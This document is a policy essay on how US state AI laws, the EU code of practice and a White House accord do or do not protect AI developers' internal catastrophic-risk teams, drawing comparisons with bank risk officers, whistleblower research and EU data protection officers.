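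Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that policymakers could formally require future preparedness. Regulators could then enforce a score, but the managers answering the questionnaire that produces it would know that a low score had legal consequences.

American law is more specific about banks. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the Federal Reserve's current rules, bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets must have a board risk committee. Those with at least $100 billion must also have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive.

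Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was large enough that US rules required it to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds, and the bank failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr (2023) found that when the bank's own measures showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions behind them instead of fully dealing with the risk.

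One failure doesn't show that the rule is useless. But the Cleveland Fed's working paper on mandatory risk oversight compared banks that the law required to add a risk committee or a risk officer with banks that it did not, and found no effect on risk from either. Some of the good results at banks with strong risk officers may therefore have come from the caution that led those banks to appoint them.

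### How a required function turns into paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that auditors often cannot check the thing the public cares about, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. Staff then arrange their work to leave a trail that an auditor can follow. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he adds that professionals start to manage the risk of being blamed, for example by writing opinions they can defend later. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because confirming that staff ran a test for biological weapons knowledge is much easier than judging whether the test would catch a dangerous model.

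Power argues mostly from examples. Research on American employment law comes closer to measuring the problem, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers to decide how to organise themselves. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how 346 organisations responded. Many created special offices and written rules, which she thought could show attention to the law while leaving managers largely free to carry on as before. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges had become more likely to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

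*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), which followed 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, is more encouraging. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers that made particular staff or a committee responsible for progress saw the broadest gains. Some programmes worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules.

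So a legal duty can do some good if it puts a particular person in charge. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because nobody can count the disasters a risk team prevented the way they can count an employer's managers each year.

### Five sets of AI rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those practices are.

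New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both require almost the same framework. The RAISE Act, in the form set by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties in Illinois start only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but California's final act has none.

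The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In December each promised to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls is 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges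 are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| | Named responsible person? | Protected resources? | Route to the board or regulator? | Protection for staff who report a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | Directors see anonymous staff reports every quarter | Yes, mainly for risk staff |
| New York | Only contacts for the state's questions | No | The company reports to a state office, but the team has no route of its own | Not in this act |
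| Illinois | Contacts, and from 2028 an auditor assesses who is in charge | No | As in California, plus a published audit | Yes, mainly for risk staff |
| EU code | Yes, by role | Yes, but without amounts | A board committee or similar body oversees the work | Yes |
| White House Accord | A team, but no named person | Not in the December commitments | An independent board committee reviews compliance | Not in the December commitments |

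Of the five, only the Accord calls for a team. This changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have several. It could matter more at xAI, which had lost much of its small safety staff by early 2026. But the White House did not publish a minimum size or budget, so a company could meet the deadline by giving three existing employees a new title. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration is considering giving the Accord legal force.

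### Who is in charge, and with what money?

New York originally went further. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of the RAISE Act required developers to designate senior compliance staff. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended law follows California's instead. This is unfortunate because the staffing requirement was among the bill's more specific duties. Developers now give the state three contacts to answer its questions, but all three could be lawyers with no say over a launch.

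Illinois takes an indirect approach, requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry them out. An auditor could simply look at an organisation chart, but one who takes "empowerment" seriously could ask when the head of risk last delayed a model and who overruled the decision.

The EU code deals most directly with conflicts of interest. It presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a senior executive who supports and monitors the risk work does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would not meet that condition, nor would a responsible scaling officer who also leads science, as Jared Kaplan did at Anthropic. Each company could give the role to someone else or show in another way that it had met the commitment.

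The code is also the only one of the five that clearly covers resources. A developer's leadership must oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Superalignment, which reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, could have cited this requirement. But the code requires only "appropriate" resources, and a finance director and a safety researcher could disagree about how much that is.

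State fines alone are unlikely to protect a risk team's budget. The three states can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A ten-person team at $500,000 per person would cost $5 million a year, five times the maximum first fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a fine there could exceed the cost of the team.

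### Protection for people who report a danger

A frontier developer in California may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a serious danger, whether to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

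Quarterly summaries give concerns a route to the board, but it can be slow. A concern received just after one summary might not reach the board for nearly three months, and the company may have released the model by then.

The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. Among the 2026 cases, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

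Journalists and outside researchers are not on SB 53's list of recipients either, so the law would not have protected David Robinson when he published his essay in The Atlantic. It probably also does not protect a safety researcher who tells an outside evaluator such as METR more than the company allows. This gap is serious because developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators.

Illinois gives risk staff similar protection (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and that part of the law takes effect in January 2027. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks, and to remind staff every year of the company's whistleblower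 policy.

Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. In health care, where the law often rewards people who report fraud against the government, employees exposed a much larger share of the frauds than in other industries. None of the three state AI laws offers a reward.

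### How data protection law guards a post

European data protection law goes much further than any of the AI rules. Since 2018, organisations that must appoint a data protection officer have had to give the regulator the officer's contact details, supply the resources for the job and let the officer report directly to top management. They must not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

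German law also requires an employer to have a serious reason for dismissing a data protection officer it is legally obliged to appoint. Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its officer in 2018 because it was restructuring and wanted to outsource the work. Two German courts found the dismissal invalid, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a country may have this stricter rule.

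Restructuring is also the usual explanation when an AI developer disbands a safety team. A rule like the one protecting data protection officers could therefore protect the head of catastrophic risk, but not the rest of the team. Even with that protection, a data protection officer has no power to stop a product.

### Could a developer dissolve its catastrophic-risk team?

Suppose a developer has a 30-person team that tests its models for catastrophic risks, and the head of the team recommends whether to release each one. In March 2028 the developer disbands the team. A research group takes over the biology tests and the security department takes over the hacking tests, but nobody takes over the head's job. The developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed both the EU code and the Accord.

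None of the three state laws would stop a developer from disbanding its risk team. They require the developer to do what its framework describes, so their effect depends on the wording the developer chose. If the framework promises that the catastrophic-risk team will test every model and that its head will make a recommendation, a developer that disbands the team must change the framework or face a fine for breaking it. If the framework promises only that "we test every model and senior staff review the results", the developer can keep that promise without the team. Its lawyers will probably prefer the less specific wording.

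| Rule | What the developer must publish or file | When |
|---|---|---|
| All three states | The new framework and a justification, if the change to it is material | Within 30 days of the change |
| All three states | Summaries of the risk assessments for its next model | By the model's release |
| Illinois | A summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report | Within 30 days of receiving the report |
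| EU code | An updated framework, sent to the EU's AI Office with a log of changes | Within five business days of confirming it |
| White House Accord | Nothing specified in the December commitments | No date |

Removing the head's recommendation from the framework would probably count as a material change, since the framework must cover internal governance. But the developer could justify it with a sentence about efficiency, and no state official has to approve it. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Every deadline falls after the decision, so the public might learn of the change only after the staff have been reassigned.

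The Illinois audit would be more thorough but would come later. If the auditor reported in December 2028, the summary would be due in January 2029, ten months after the team ended. The auditor could criticise the developer for leaving nobody senior in charge. Leaving the role empty would not necessarily violate the act, because it requires the auditor to assess such people but does not require the developer to have them.

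The EU code would be the hardest to satisfy. The developer would have to show the AI Office who now monitors the risk work and whether those people have enough resources. It could meet this requirement by appointing a suitable executive, without re-creating the team. Under the Accord, it would have to either claim that some other group counted as its internal team or break a voluntary promise.

Dissolving the team might also affect who can safely report a danger. Staff who still run tests would remain covered employees under California law, but those who moved to ordinary product work would probably lose that status for anything they noticed later.

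All three states prohibit a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it is carrying out its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the framework said that a dedicated team reviewed every model, the developer could not claim that the team still did so after it had stopped. SB 53 was already in force during the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, but it did not settle the dispute because it does not require a developer to state whether any particular team exists.

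New York could fix part of this with a small amendment. Large developers must already file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it whenever the information in it changes materially. If the amendment also required them to list their head of catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the state each time they replaced that person or left the post empty.
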